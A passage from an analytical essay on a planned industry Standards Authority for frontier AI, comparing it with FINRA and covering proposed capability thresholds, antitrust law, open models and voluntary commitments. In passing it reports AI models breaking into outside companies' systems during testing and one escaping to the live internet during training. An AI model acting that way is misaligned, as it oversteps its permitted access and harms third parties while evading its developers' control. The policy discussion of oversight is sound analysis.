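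The authority would support testing only before release, so this testing shares the weakness Altman had just criticised in the older frameworks and would not have covered OpenAI's research model. The authority could still affect training through its other tasks. Its reporting guidelines could include escapes from a training environment, and its work on voluntary commitments could turn the accord's vague promise to monitor training into a definite standard, for example by setting how soon a person must respond to an alert.

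The three companies planning the authority are all American, and none publishes the weights of its leading models. Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord but are not among the planners. The reported candidates to lead the authority included former officials such as Condoleezza Rice, but its potential scientific advisers had closer ties to the industry. They included Beth Barnes, who leads METR, and Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both have relevant expertise, but Barnes would be advising a body that sets the qualifications for auditors while her own organisation audits AI companies.

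By early December, there had apparently been no confirmed launch.

### How it differs from FINRA

The companies based their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA's rules are binding because federal law and a federal agency back them.

| | FINRA | The planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Federal securities law | An agreement among companies |
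| Supervisor | The Securities and Exchange Commission, which reviews its rules and penalties | None under the September plan |
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerage firms that deal with the public | Apparently voluntary |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not announced |
| Funding | Largely from the firms it oversees | Mostly from industry, in Hassabis's proposal |

A broker that FINRA expels generally cannot continue to do business with the public, but an AI company that left the Standards Authority could keep training models and would stop funding the authority. If three members shared the budget equally and one resigned to avoid an unwelcome finding, the authority would lose a third of its income. So the funding that Hassabis proposed is less of a problem in itself than the members' freedom to leave.

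The companies had wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that the plan for it stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. According to Asianet Newsable, the White House had told the companies to reach a consensus among themselves before the government became involved. If so, the authority could be a first stage, with official backing to follow. But if it works without supervision for a year or two, people may also argue that supervision is unnecessary.

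### The November essay on shared thresholds

Altman and Brockman made the most explicit proposal for a condition on further progress in their 30 November essay, "People must remain in control of the future". They argued for limiting how intelligent AI systems become relative to people, and for changing those limits as safety techniques improve. They wrote that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

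They favoured basing the thresholds on perplexity, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, eight days earlier. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor the models. OpenAI's *ai policy window* had already said that technical work inside individual companies would not be enough, and that the industry needed shared standards on "when development should slow or stop".

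This goes further than the accord, because a company that could not show adequate safeguards would have to stop advancing. But the essay does not specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes. It is also unclear who would review the evidence. If each company reviewed its own, one that was falling behind could judge its monitoring good enough. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same. That commitment is significant, but outsiders could test it only once there was an agreed way to tell when control was at risk.

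### Company responsibility and the evidence of danger

Zuckerberg prefers to leave responsibility with each company. The accord likewise states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and he called the accord a significant positive step. There are good reasons for this view. A company knows its own systems best, it can act without waiting for rivals to agree, and a common standard may be out of date before it is finished.

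The reply is that a company does not bear all the harm it causes. A company with an unreliable chatbot loses customers, so it has a reason to improve it. But Hugging Face was the victim of a test it had no part in, and could not have protected itself by choosing a different supplier. The argument for company responsibility would be more convincing if developers had to compensate the people they harmed, because they would then have a financial reason to contain their training runs.

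In September Huang called predictions that AI might destroy humanity "irresponsible" and "not grounded on science", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He is right that nobody can reliably estimate the probability. Nvidia earns much of its money by selling chips to the companies that might slow down, though this commercial interest does not make his argument wrong.

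But much of the case for coordination does not depend on the risk of extinction. Models in testing have broken into outside companies' systems, and one in training reached the live internet. Requiring every developer to isolate its training runs would be worthwhile even if Huang were right about extinction, and the accord he signed includes a promise against unintended hacking. His objection applies more to a limit on how capable models may become, which is much more expensive and harder to justify from the accidents so far.

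### Antitrust law and open models

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to test sandboxes in the same way would probably be defensible, since the companies would still compete on their products. An agreement to train no model beyond a certain level is riskier, because the companies would give up competing on the quality that customers pay for. A safety motive might not make such an agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding was lawful because competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

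Amodei therefore wants the government to give frontier companies a waiver. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption or new legislation to begin its work on safety. Both positions are reasonable. A company can adopt safety cases and admit auditors on its own, but the shared limits that Altman proposed in November would be much safer legally with government approval. FINRA also has an advantage here, because courts have given some antitrust protection to rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises.

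Aidan Gomez, who leads the Canadian company Cohere, opposes a waiver. He accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and argued that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules for such an important technology. He does not dispute that AI needs guardrails, but he is concerned about whose interests they protect.

Developers of open models have particular reason to worry, because once they publish a model's weights, they cannot monitor its users or withdraw it. A standard that required either would exclude them. Expensive audits could also favour companies that already have large safety teams. These objections are serious for rules about release but weaker for rules about training. Before publishing the weights, an open developer controls the computers the model runs on and can isolate and monitor the run just as a closed developer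 can. An authority could reduce the remaining burden by applying its rules only to the most capable models and giving smaller developers a vote on those rules.

### Whether a promise can bind a defector

The last dispute is about companies that break an agreement or never sign one. Stan reports that Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised reliance on self-regulation. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said independent audits are a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" measure until the companies settle and publish their commitments. On this view, only law can work, because a company that expects to gain from racing will not give up that gain to keep a promise it can withdraw.

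Supporters of voluntary agreements can reply that companies may prefer to hold back together, as in the first version of the example with two companies. If so, good evaluators might be enough, since each company would mainly need reassurance that the others are holding back too. The endorsements of Amodei's plan are only weak evidence for this, because a company gives up very little by agreeing in public. Voluntary standards can also help prepare for later laws by showing legislators which safeguards work and what they cost.

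The argument for law is stronger for companies that have not joined. One developer outside the agreement could undo much of its value and would put pressure on its members to loosen it. American law could bind such a company if it operated in the United States, but not one that trained its models in China, and Amodei acknowledged that it would be difficult to win China's cooperation. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, thought the necessary coordination between companies and countries "highly unrealistic". She suggested that governments instead hold companies responsible for the risks they create and limit their access to the electricity and water that data centres need. Limiting electricity would restrain a defector before a training run began, but it would slow careful developers as much as careless ones.
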